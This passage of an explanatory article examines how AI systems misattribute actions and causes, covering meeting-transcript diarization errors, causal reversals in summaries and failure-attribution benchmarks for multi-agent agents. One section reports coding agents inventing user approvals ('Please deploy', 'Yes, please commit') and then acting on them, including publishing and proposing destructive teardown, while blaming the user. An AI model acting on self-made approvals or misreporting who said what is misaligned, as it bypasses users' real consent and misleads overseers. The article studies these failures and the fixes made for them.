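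The reversal curse makes a fact harder to retrieve in one direction, and a model that can't retrieve the fact may fall back on what is typical. Although the reversal curse doesn't by itself make a model call a whistleblower an offender, it could have contributed to the answer about Hood. Nobody has tested whether it did.

### How people compare

Like the human summarizers discussed earlier, listeners make some of the same mistakes. In *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences* (2003), the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played sentences to people and asked them who had done the act or to whom it had been done. They made more mistakes with passives than with actives, especially when the passive described something unlikely, such as a man biting a dog. Clefts that put the actor first were about as easy as ordinary actives, although they are much rarer. This suggests that listeners partly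 relied on assuming that the first participant was the actor, and that unfamiliar grammar was not the main difficulty.

Context doesn't remove these expectations. *Expecting the unexpected* points out that people's knowledge of the real world affects how they process implausible events even in fiction, where they have good reason to expect such events.

Emura and Sugawara also gave their test with the sums to people. Without sums, accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower for implausible sentences than for plausible ones, and with sums it was 6.4 points lower. Only 14 participants remained after screening, too few to test whether the difference was more than chance.

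People also misremember who did what for reasons unrelated to grammar. In *False Recollection of the Role Played by an Actor in an Event* (2013), the psychologists Alan Kersten and Julie Earles and a colleague showed people short videos and later asked whether they had seen a particular person perform a particular act. Viewers were more likely to credit someone with another person's act if both people had appeared in the same event. They often made this error with high confidence and reported remembering what they had described. Older adults were also more likely than younger ones to combine a familiar person with a familiar act from a different event.

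Hood and the people who paid the bribes were also part of the same story, as are the contractors on a shift. But a witness who mixes up two people can't watch the event again, while a model summarizing a log still has the log in its context.

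## Mixing up speakers, users and the model itself

Having the source in context only helps if the source credits the right people. A meeting transcript may not, because software produced it from sound. Suppose Ruiz and Hale had this exchange on a call before the clean-up script ran:

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruiz | That script still points at the live database. |
| 2 | Hale | I made a backup earlier. |
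| 3 | Ruiz | Did you test it? |
| 4 | Hale | Yeah, I'll run the script at ten. |

To summarize the call, meeting software has to work out who spoke when (engineers call this diarization) and transcribe the words. Some tools diarize first and transcribe each piece, while others do the two separately and match the results by time. A language model then rewrites the first-person speech as third-person prose. Any of these stages can produce a who-did-what error:

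| Stage | What goes wrong | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Diarization | Lines 1 and 2 become one turn, labeled "Ruiz" | Ruiz said he had made a backup. |
| Transcription | "I made a backup" becomes "I'd make a backup" | Hale advised Ruiz to make a backup. |
| Third-person prose | The model takes "I" in line 4 to be Ruiz | Ruiz said he would run the script at ten. |

Only the last error comes from the language model. The first two summaries are faithful to a wrong transcript, so comparing them with the transcript would not reveal the errors, and someone would have to listen to the recording.

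"You" is harder to replace with a name than "I", because a transcript labels the speaker but rarely records whom they were addressing. On a call between two people, "you" has to be the other person, but in a meeting of five, the model has to work out who it is from the conversation.

### How often speaker labels are wrong

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a common method of labeling speakers. Google's live speech recognition split the audio into segments. A second program turned the voice in each segment into a list of numbers and compared it, by cosine similarity, with a short sample of each participant's voice. The whole segment got the label of the participant whose sample was closest, so a segment with two speakers was always partly mislabeled.

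In one AMI meeting, a participant offered to explain something, a second said "yeah", a third asked whether the first had annotated the code nicely, and the first answered. Google's software merged all four turns into one segment, and the labeling program assigned the whole segment to the person who had only said "yeah". A summary based on that transcript would attribute the offer, the question and the answer to this person.

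Across 16 AMI meetings, about 22% of the speech was labeled with the wrong speaker. Even the best possible label for each segment would have left 9.5% wrong, because many segments contained more than one speaker. He et al. cut the error to about 10% by splitting mixed segments and letting participants correct the labels during the meeting, although GPT-4o stood in for the participants. Labeling speakers live is also harder than labeling them afterwards from the whole recording.

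Most tests report a broader measure, the diarization error rate:

error rate = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong person) / total speech

False speech is noise or silence that the software mistakes for speech. Of the three kinds of error, only confusion between speakers attributes one person's words to another. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading models and found that missed speech caused the most errors, followed by confusion between speakers, which was a particular problem in recordings with many speakers.

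Two other studies from 2026 show how much the recording matters. For *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), research assistants checked the labels in seven American public meetings by correcting the software's draft, which may have led them to overlook some errors. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested current transcription services on office meetings recorded with a single microphone in the room.

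| Study | Recordings | Error | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 16 research meetings, labeled live | 22% | Wrong speaker only |
| Lanzendörfer and colleagues | 197 hours in five languages | 11.2% for the best model, PyannoteAI | All three parts |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* | Council-style meetings | At most 6.8% | All three parts |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* | Noisier school-committee sessions | 17% to 22% | All three parts |
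| Vispute and colleagues | 129 office meetings | 25% for PyannoteAI; 42% to 44% for AssemblyAI, Deepgram, OpenAI and ElevenLabs | All three parts |

The last row overstates the problem. About 30% of the speech in those meetings overlapped, and the four services with the highest error rates labeled only one speaker at a time, so they missed somebody whenever two people talked at once. The scoring also counted even small timing errors at the start and end of each turn.

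Word counts better show how much speech was put under the wrong name. Vispute and colleagues scored each transcript twice, once ignoring speakers and once counting words under the wrong speaker as errors. Counting those words raised the error rate from 30% to 34% for ElevenLabs, from 32% to 37% for AssemblyAI and from 32% to 55% for Deepgram. A misplaced word usually counts twice, as missing from one person's speech and extra in another's, so the increases suggest that about 2%, 3% and 12% of the words were under the wrong name. These estimates are rough because the two scores treat overlapping speech differently. Vispute and colleagues did the work at Foyer, a company whose own system was in the comparison.

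Telling people apart is harder when an assistant has to recognize them from one meeting to the next. The office meetings had 12 participants in all, but when Vispute and colleagues connected each service to the same voice-matching system, it found 14 to 16 people in ElevenLabs' transcripts, 71 in OpenAI's and 75 in PyannoteAI's. An assistant asked what Hale promised last month may miss some of his promises if the system has split him into several people, or include promises he never made if it has merged him with somebody else.

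### From a wrong label to a false sentence

A transcript usually names each speaker without showing how close the choice between speakers was. The labeling program may have rated Ruiz's voice only slightly more likely than Hale's for line 2, but the language model is given only Ruiz's name beside "I made a backup earlier". It replaces "I" with "Ruiz", which turns the guess into a plain statement that Ruiz made the backup. Vispute and colleagues point out that a word under the wrong name can give somebody a commitment they never made, while a missing word only makes the record less complete. They have not measured how often this happens in summaries.

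*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, notes that language models can compensate for some wrong words and speaker labels when they summarize a meeting. If a transcript attributes "Thanks, Ruiz, I'll run it at ten" to Ruiz, a model may infer that somebody else was speaking. "I made a backup earlier" offers no such clue, since either speaker could have made one.

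The published error rates also leave out swapped names, a potentially serious mistake. Many tools first label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and a person or program adds the names later. If the two names are swapped, the transcript attributes every statement in the meeting to the wrong person. The usual scoring would miss this because it first matches the labels to the real speakers in whatever way gives the fewest errors.

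### From an assertion to an act

Even if every label is correct, line 2 shows only that Hale said he had made a backup. A summary that reads "Hale made a backup" presents his claim as fact. This is the viewpoint distortion that Ramnath and colleagues found in 20.8% of their summaries.

The distortion tended to occur at the start of a summary. People often begin a chat with an assistant by explaining why they need help, and the summaries repeated these explanations as facts. Ramnath and colleagues' definition also covers what speakers say they are doing or will do. If a summary based only on line 4 said "Hale ran the script at ten", it would present a plan as a completed act.

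Line 4 is also easy to misreport, because Hale's "yeah" could mean that he had tested the backup, or it could just be a way of starting his next sentence. Writing "Hale tested the backup" presents the reading that favors him as fact and hides that it rests on one casual word. "Ruiz asked whether Hale had tested the backup, and Hale said 'yeah'" is longer but keeps the ambiguity.

Researchers disagree about whether viewpoint distortion is an error. Ramnath and colleagues consider it subjective and don't count it as a hallucination. They note that an earlier collection of dialogue summaries doesn't treat it as an error. Models differ widely in how well they detect it. When asked whether a summary contained it, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 78% (guessing gives 50%), compared with 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52% for Llama 3.1 70B.

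Dropping "said" also makes a wrong speaker label harder to notice. If a summary reads "Ruiz said he had made a backup", Ruiz can object that he never said it. If it reads "Ruiz made a backup", readers can't tell that the claim came from something said on a call, so they may look for the backup instead of checking the recording.

### When the model is one of the speakers

In a typed chat with an AI system, software records who sent each message, so nobody has to recognize voices. Users have still reported cases where a model attributed its own words to them.

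The programmer Gareth Dwyer described two of these cases from January 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, with its permission checks turned off. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) says he asked the agent to show him a local preview of an article and list the five worst typos. It found five, wrote that they were all intentional, and added "Please deploy". It then published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

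In the other case, Claude had failed to complete a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try again. It then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and, speaking as Dwyer, said it would check the remaining routes by hand.

In April, Dwyer (2026) returned to the subject in *Claude mixes up who said what*, reporting two cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then insisted that the user had given the order. In the other, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning whether to save its changes to the project's history, and treated its own question as the user's consent.

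All four cases are speaker misattributions, and in three of them Claude credited the user with an instruction or approval. They are anecdotes, and Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months. Nobody has published an error rate, and there is no count of the sessions without errors.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young described similar behavior in Claude Code sessions that were monitoring the training of other models. Both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 occasionally wrote themselves a message beginning with the word "Human" and followed the instructions in it. A commenter had seen Claude ask whether to commit some changes. After a notice that a background task had finished, the words "Yes, please commit" appeared, though the commenter hadn't typed them. When the commenter said so, Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and disregarded it, unlike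 in Dwyer's first case.

A model can also shift blame without inventing a message. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a long session in which Bensen and a model wrote a document together. He asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology, and the model replied that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". Both had contributed to the problem, but the reply attributed it only to Bensen. He chose the example from his own sessions for its clarity, so it also doesn't show how often this happens.

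### A fault in the software or in the model

Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that runs the model and passes messages to and from it. If the harness stored some of Claude's own text as a user message, the conversation record would support Claude's insistence that the user wrote it.

In Claude Code, the label "user" doesn't reliably mark a person's words, because the software by design also applies it to a lot of text that no user wrote. A developer's analysis of one project's history (sg4tech, 2026) found that 86.7% of the entries labeled "user" were probably not typed by a person. They were mostly tool results and instructions that the software had inserted.

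Claude Code has also had real bugs of this kind. According to Anthropic's release notes, it had treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Those messages came from outside the model, though, while Claude itself seems to have written the disputed sentences in Dwyer's cases.

In April 2026, Anthropic traced a wave of complaints about Claude Code's quality to three other faults in the harness. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, highlights one that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning and made it seem forgetful. This fault can't explain what Dwyer saw in January, because Anthropic introduced it on March 26. Losing earlier reasoning could still conceivably make it harder for a model to recognize its own words.

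A language model's training text contains both sides of many conversations, so it can write a user's reply as easily as its own. Markers between messages normally keep it from writing the user's messages. If it writes a plausible user reply anyway, that reply becomes part of its context, and the model may then treat it as something the user wrote. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text rather than by its label.

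An experiment on open models also shows that they can lose track of which words were their own. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six Gemma and Llama models a series of word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model supplied the second. When asked right away who had supplied the second word, the models always recognized their own. When asked only after a series of pairs, without feedback on their answers, they recognized 38% of their own words, compared with 76% of the user's.

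The models therefore credited the user with 76% of the words the user had supplied and 62% of the words the models had supplied themselves, so their answers depended only weakly on who had supplied the word. One model attributed almost every word to the user, but the other five still recognized only about 45% of their own words, which is worse than guessing. None of the six was a Claude model, though, and single words are much harder to attribute than a sentence such as "Please deploy".

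*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a place where such a fault could occur. In a simple game, models had to reply "Go ahead" if a certain message was their own and make a guess if it came from the user. The researchers kept the message the same but changed the part of the hidden units that marks whose message it is, and the models became more likely to take the other player's part. A fault in this internal mark could therefore cause a mix-up even if the harness labeled everything correctly, but the experiment doesn't show that such faults occur by themselves.

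Reports from other products suggest that the cause is not a bug specific to Claude Code. After his April article, Dwyer heard of similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and came to doubt his first explanation. The problems often seemed to start when a conversation neared the model's context limit.

The clearest diagnosis comes from Cursor, a different programming tool. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a May 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user of Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the agent had offered several options and then acted on the reply "I choose B", which the user had never sent. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. Their software sometimes prompted the model to continue after it had already finished, and the model sometimes copied the labels that mark a user's message into its own output, where the copies looked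 like real messages. The staff later said they had made the first problem much less common but were still working on the second.

In the Claude Code case, Claude's insistence that "that was your message" can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. The raw session record would be more useful. If "Please deploy" appears there as part of Claude's output, Claude wrote the sentence and then misread it as the user's. If it appears as a user message that nobody typed, the harness caused at least part of the error.

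### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Dwyer publicly, but it has changed Claude Code. According to its release notes, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to keep the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This closely matches the LessWrong case, in which "Yes, please commit" followed such a notice. The wording of the notes suggests that Anthropic had seen approvals invented within a session. That points toward the model as the source of the error, although Anthropic made the fix in the harness.

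Messages from scheduled tasks and other programs can also no longer approve a pending action in Claude Code's automatic mode. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) dates both changes to between May 21 and July 19, 2026, and lists related ones. For example, an agent in one session can no longer pass a user's permission to another session, and an agent that assigns work to a second agent can't approve that work on the user's behalf.

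These changes make a false approval less likely to trigger an action. But the approval stays in the transcript, so a model that later summarizes the session could still report that the user agreed.

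## Errors about cause and responsibility

A retelling can credit every act and remark to the right party and still misreport why something happened. In the running incident, Hale ran a script despite Ruiz's warning, and it deleted 1,200 records before a monitoring program cut the connection. A model could get the causes wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | Faulty retelling | What the source supports |
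|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | Hale ran the script because 1,200 records had disappeared. | The script deleted the records. |
| Sequence told as cause | Ruiz's warning prompted Hale to run the script. | The warning came before the run. |
| One factor told as the only cause | The wrong database address alone caused the loss. | Hale also chose to run the script after a warning. |
| Remedy told as harm | The monitoring program destroyed the records by cutting the connection. | The deletions came before the cut. |

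The last error is a special case of a reversed cause. It has its own row because it presents a safeguard, the monitoring program, as the cause of the problem, and a reader who believes this might switch the program off.

A retelling that turns a sequence of events into cause and effect can still be true. The claim that the deletions triggered the monitoring program is probably right, but it is a guess stated as fact. Naming only one factor is usually harmless. "The script deleted live records because it pointed at the live database" omits Hale's decision but doesn't rule it out. It would be false only with a word like "alone" or "only".

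When the source states a cause, as in "the records disappeared because the script pointed at the live database," the model only has to copy it. If the source is a list of timestamped entries, the model has to infer the cause, and it can get this wrong even if it reads every entry correctly. Different tests measure these two abilities, and a model's score on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Copying a stated cause

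Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether models stick to the causes that a text gives. The models had to say whether one event in a short story caused another. To create the stories, the team strung events into chains, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. A model then turned each chain into a story that spelled out every link. To check that the roughly 2,500 stories were clear, team members who hadn't seen the chains tried to reconstruct them from a sample of 100 stories, and succeeded 98% of the time.

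GPT-4o did very well on stories that gave events in causal order. When a story went backwards, such as one that started with a fundraiser and then explained that a wine tasting had made it possible, the model often took whichever event came first in the text to be the cause. Longer causal chains made this worse. Asking the model to reason step by step, or showing it worked examples, barely helped. This error could matter for retelling incident reports, which often open with the damage and work back to its origin.

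Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories that were told in causal order but had causal links that defied common sense. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her happier, and being happier helps her think more clearly. They then repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. A model wrote new sentences for some of these stories, while the rest used sentences from the web. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

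| Sentences | Does the cause fit the model's expectations? | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning | From the model's own chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Yes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | No | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From the web | Yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| From the web | No | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model put all the events of a story in causal order, and the researchers read the answer off that ordering. This nearly removed the effect of expectation and helped just as much with the backward stories. The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the model a backward story together with its own ordering and asked again. They suspect that building the ordering makes a model work through the whole text, whereas it can take a shortcut when asked directly.

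Part of the improvement may arise because a request for a chain implies that all the events are connected, so the model only has to find their order. A direct question leaves open whether two events are related. The questions could also concern events several links apart. In one chain, streambank erosion eventually leads to higher prices, and a careful reader could follow every link and still hesitate to say that erosion causes higher prices. The 52% result, about what a coin flip would give, therefore probably exaggerates how often GPT-4o would get a directly stated cause wrong in a summary.

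These scores are also from 2024. In the tests with nested sentences, a newer model that could reason at length did much better on implausible events, so current models may well do better on implausible causes too. But the early-2026 study of leading models' summaries still found causal reversals.

When an event has several causes, a model may report one of them as if it were the only one. In another of the test stories, heavy rain causes a power cut and floods the streets, and together these cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o did worse on such stories than on simple chains, but the drop was much smaller than for backward stories or implausible links. Each question covered only one pair of events, though, so the test would miss a model that correctly answers that the power cut and the flooding each contributed to the jam but then names only the flooding in a summary.

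### Inferring which agent caused a failure

Many systems now split a task among several AI agents. One might plan, another write code, and a third check the code. The log records which agent took each step, but not which step caused a wrong result. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding that step and the agent responsible for it.

Most work on the subject uses a definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and let the run continue from there. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step *t* is a decisive error if this one correction turns failure into success. The blame goes to the earliest such step:

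t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

In an invented example, a user asks a team of four AI agents to delete old records from a test database. The agents delete 1,200 records from the live database instead.

| Step | Agent | Action | Result of correcting this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the Coder to clear old records from the test database | No error to correct |
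| 2 | Coder | Looks up the address and picks the live database | Success |
| 3 | Coder | Writes a script that uses this address | Success |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the script without comparing the address with a list of live databases, which is its job | Success, because the Coder then fixes the address |
| 5 | Runner | Runs the script, which deletes the live records | Failure, because the Runner can only refuse, which leaves the job undone |

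Correcting step 2, 3 or 4 would have made the run succeed. Step 2 is the earliest of these, so the Coder is responsible at step 2. Other agents may still be at fault. *ReCast* (2026), a paper on a method for finding such steps, points out that the steps a label leaves out may also contain errors.

A retelling could report all five steps correctly, with the right actor for each, and then conclude that the Runner caused the failure. That conclusion is a separate claim about responsibility, which the log doesn't contain. The scores below therefore measure wrong blame, not how often acts are misattributed.

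Rerunning a system from every step takes a lot of computation, so three experts labeled the 184 logs of failed runs in Who&When, which come from 127 systems. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. According to *AgenTracer*, which describes a small model trained for this task, leading reasoning models generally scored below 10%.

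### Accuracy in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Who&When logs to several leading American models. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese models for comparison with its own small model. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checked how each agent had used the information it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark with much fuller logs of 220 failures.

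A fifth source of data is *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the cause of each failure is known without asking experts.

| Logs | Judge or method | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
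| Who&When, hand-built systems | BLADE | 59% | 31% | Guo and colleagues |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | BLADE | 67% | 54% | Guo and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | Qwen3.8-Max | 65% | 72% | Su and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, runs of one system | BLADE | 84% | 81% | Guo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57% | 32% | Su and colleagues |
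| TraceElephant | Best method, with reruns | 67% | 33% | Chen and colleagues |

Inserted errors are evidently easier to find than natural ones. In runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, BLADE found 81% of inserted errors but only 31% of natural ones. Run length explains some of the gap, but BLADE still found 56% of inserted errors in runs with more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors may stand out because they don't follow from what the agents were doing before.

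Inserting an error can also leave traces in the log. Guo and colleagues found that Magentic-One keeps a separate record of each instruction its lead agent gives. In 636 of 811 runs, the only instruction that differed from this record was the inserted error. The researchers removed the record before testing. A judge with access to the record might score well by comparing it with the instructions in the log, without analyzing the failure.

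BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks, for the most likely of these links, whether the agent used the information faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one or introduced a new one. Finally, a judge reads the whole log and these findings and picks the step responsible for the failure. Averaged over five sets of logs, the findings raised step accuracy from 52.0% to 57.6%. Giving the judge only the links between steps helped much less.

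One failure in *BLADE* began with a copying error. The agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, and code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. To blame the right step, a judge has to notice that the code's output was correct and the agent misreported it.

How reliably a failure can be attributed also depends on what the log contains. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. If the Planner's message were missing from the invented log, nobody could tell whether the Coder picked the wrong database itself or got the wrong address from the Planner. On TraceElephant, hiding the agents' inputs and the description of the system reduced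 accuracy from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. Letting the judge rerun the system to test possible causes raised step accuracy to 33%.

The judges behind these TraceElephant scores also had the correct answer to the task, which somebody investigating a real failure often won't have. Without it, the methods that used only the log got at most 59% of agents and 26% of steps right on average.

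### The right agent at the wrong step

In most of these tests, judges identify the agent far more often than the step. Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit a test set of 28 logs from hand-built systems, with Opus 5 naming the right agent in 23 and the right step in 10. They counted whichever agent had performed the chosen step as the model's answer, so in the 13 logs where only the agent was right, Opus 5 must have picked a different step by the same agent. In the invented log, this would mean blaming the Coder for writing the script instead of for choosing the address.

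With so few logs, Opus 5's true step accuracy could be anywhere from about 21% to 54%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, got one more log right, but that difference is too small to show which model is more accurate.

The agent scores are also less impressive than they look. Gemma 4B, a very small model, got 17 of the 28 agents right but only 2 of the steps. The logs average 29 steps, so an agent that takes many of them is easy to guess. A retelling that names the right agent may still describe the wrong mistake, which won't help anyone trying to fix the real one.

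On Who&When Pro, by contrast, all five Chinese models that Su and colleagues tested chose the right step more often than the right agent, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Qwen3.8-Max got 72% of steps and 65% of agents right, so in at least 7% of the runs it must have found the right step but named the wrong agent. In some of the systems, several agents act in one numbered round, so a model can choose the right round but the wrong agent. Differences in how the models wrote the agents' names could also have lowered the scores. But when only one agent acts in a step and the model names another, the model has made a who-did-what error.

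Judges sometimes pick the wrong step because the consequences of an error can look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong thing at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the later steps trying to recover and going wrong again. A method that scores each step separately may choose one of these failed recoveries because they look more obviously wrong than a single click. Similarly, in the invented log, the deletion of 1,200 records is much more striking than the choice of an address.

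Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore shift some of the suspicion from a late step to the earlier steps it drew on. They estimate which steps those were from the attention weights of a small open model. With Qwen3.5-9B, this method found the right step in 34% of the Who&When logs from hand-built systems. The best other method they tried with the same model reached 22%.

A model may also fail to use information it has. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the culprit from the hidden units of small open models, a method similar to that of the binding experiments. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier got 48% of steps right in logs from automatically built systems, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The researchers then connected attention heads that focused on the culprit to heads that shaped the answer, which raised the model's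 accuracy to 30%.

They interpret this as the model having the answer but not outputting it, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. The classifier learned from labeled logs in the same benchmark, whereas the model got only a prompt. The classifier could have learned which kinds of steps or positions in a log experts tend to label, as well as how to detect what the model had computed.

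### Guessing by position

A step's position in the log can by itself help identify which step caused a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. Most failed runs ended with the agent giving up, for example by handing the customer to a human. In three sets of such runs, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time. No judge or other method they tested on those sets did better.

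Always naming the last step can score well because of how failures are labelled. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first action after which the task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the other runs the agent stopped without having made the task impossible, so by convention the label marks the point where it gave up, which is normally at the end. When they counted only failures with a step that reruns could confirm, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

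The same study shows how much a judge's score can depend on being told the labeling convention. A Mistral model found the labeled step in 41% of one set of airline runs, and in 85% after the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step. The lower score apparently came from looking for a different kind of step rather than from misreading the runs. GPT-4o tended to name a cause early in the run, which counts as wrong when the label is at the end. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, blaming a step that is too late, so whether a judge's answer counts as too early or too late depends partly on who wrote the labels.

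On Who&When, guessing by position does much worse because the labels are more spread out. Always naming the first step gets 16% in the logs from automatically built systems, and always naming the last gets about 12% in those from hand-built systems. The Who&When paper originally reported a best step accuracy of 8.8% for hand-built systems, which is lower than that guess. Published results for automatically built systems range from 12.5% to 51.6%, so some methods do worse than always naming the first step and others do more than three times as well. The 2026 scores in the table are well above both guesses. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that studies report how far a method beats the best guess by position, since readers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the method used the log's contents.

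### When there is no single culprit

The search for a decisive step assumes that there is one, and people can reasonably disagree about which one it is. Here is how three published rules would assign blame in the invented log:

| Rule | Used in | Culprit |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction alone brings success | Who&When | The Coder, at step 2 |
| The point where an agent responsible for catching the error misses it | TraceElephant | The Checker, at step 4 |
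| The first action that puts the goal out of reach | Naagarajan and Streif's reruns | The Runner, at step 5 |

All three agree on what each agent did. A judge that blames the Checker would be wrong on Who&When and right on TraceElephant, without misreading the log in either case.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that more than one pair of agent and step can meet the Who&When test. Choosing the earliest pair leaves a single answer, but it also makes agents that act late, such as checkers, less likely to be blamed. It is also possible that no step meets the test. If a run contains two unrelated errors, each enough to spoil the result, correcting only one still leaves a failure, so neither counts as decisive.

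Runs often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of annotated logs, 81% of the 143 logs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. In other runs, no agent is to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behavior hadn't caused the failure. A judge required to blame an agent would have been wrong in all 12.

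Kim and colleagues (2026) make this objection most fully in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that what counts as a mistake depends on how an analyst thinks the agents should have worked. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would let them start by writing code, so the two analysts blame different steps.

MP-Bench, a benchmark published in March 2026, preserves experts' disagreements about which steps contributed to an agent's failure. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and judged whether each step contributed to the failure. When they thought a step did, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the steps at fault in up to about 60% of cases. The benchmark ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, so a developer can start with the ones that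 every expert considered a mistake.

In and colleagues found that a model gives different answers when asked several times, and that these match the experts' different views well. They conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks came from insisting on one right answer rather than from the models. This is only partly convincing, because allowing several attempts and several acceptable answers would also raise the score of a judge that guessed. The improvement needs to be compared with guessing, in the way Naagarajan and Streif propose. The much higher scores on inserted errors fit In and colleagues' view, because the culprit there is clear, but they also fit the simpler view that inserted errors are easy to spot.

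Experts sometimes agree more closely than this. For TraceElephant, their agreement before any discussion was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That benchmark has an explicit rule for errors that a later agent should have caught, which may have raised agreement. Some recent scoring methods also accept more than one answer. *RecordRoute* (2026), for example, counts an answer as correct if it names any accepted agent and any accepted step.

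Naming the type of mistake isn't necessarily easier than finding the step where it happened. In *ATBench* (2026), a collection of safe and unsafe runs by AI agents, people agreed only 67% of the time on how an agent had failed. The benchmark allows just one main label of each type per unsafe run, and *ATBench* notes that this may exclude other valid readings when a failure has several causes.

Agreement is much better on a coarser question. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators and model judges decided whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault or the fault of something else, such as a defect in the task. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.93, and the best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code and tests, reached 0.83. Weaker models mainly erred by blaming defects in the task for failures that the agent had caused.

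## Finding and preventing these errors

A role swap is hard to catch because every word of the false sentence also occurs in the source. Suppose a source contains the sentence "Ruiz warned Hale about the script". A simple checker could count how many of a retelling's words, or pairs of neighboring words, also appear in that sentence:

| Retelling | True? | Words found in the source | Word pairs found in the source |
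|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz warned Hale about the script. | Yes | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Hale warned Ruiz about the script. | No | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Hale was warned about the script by Ruiz. | Yes | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

Counting single words doesn't distinguish the sentence with swapped roles from the correct original. Counting word pairs lowers the swapped sentence's score, but the correct passive sentence scores even lower, so any cutoff that rejects the swapped sentence also rejects the passive one.

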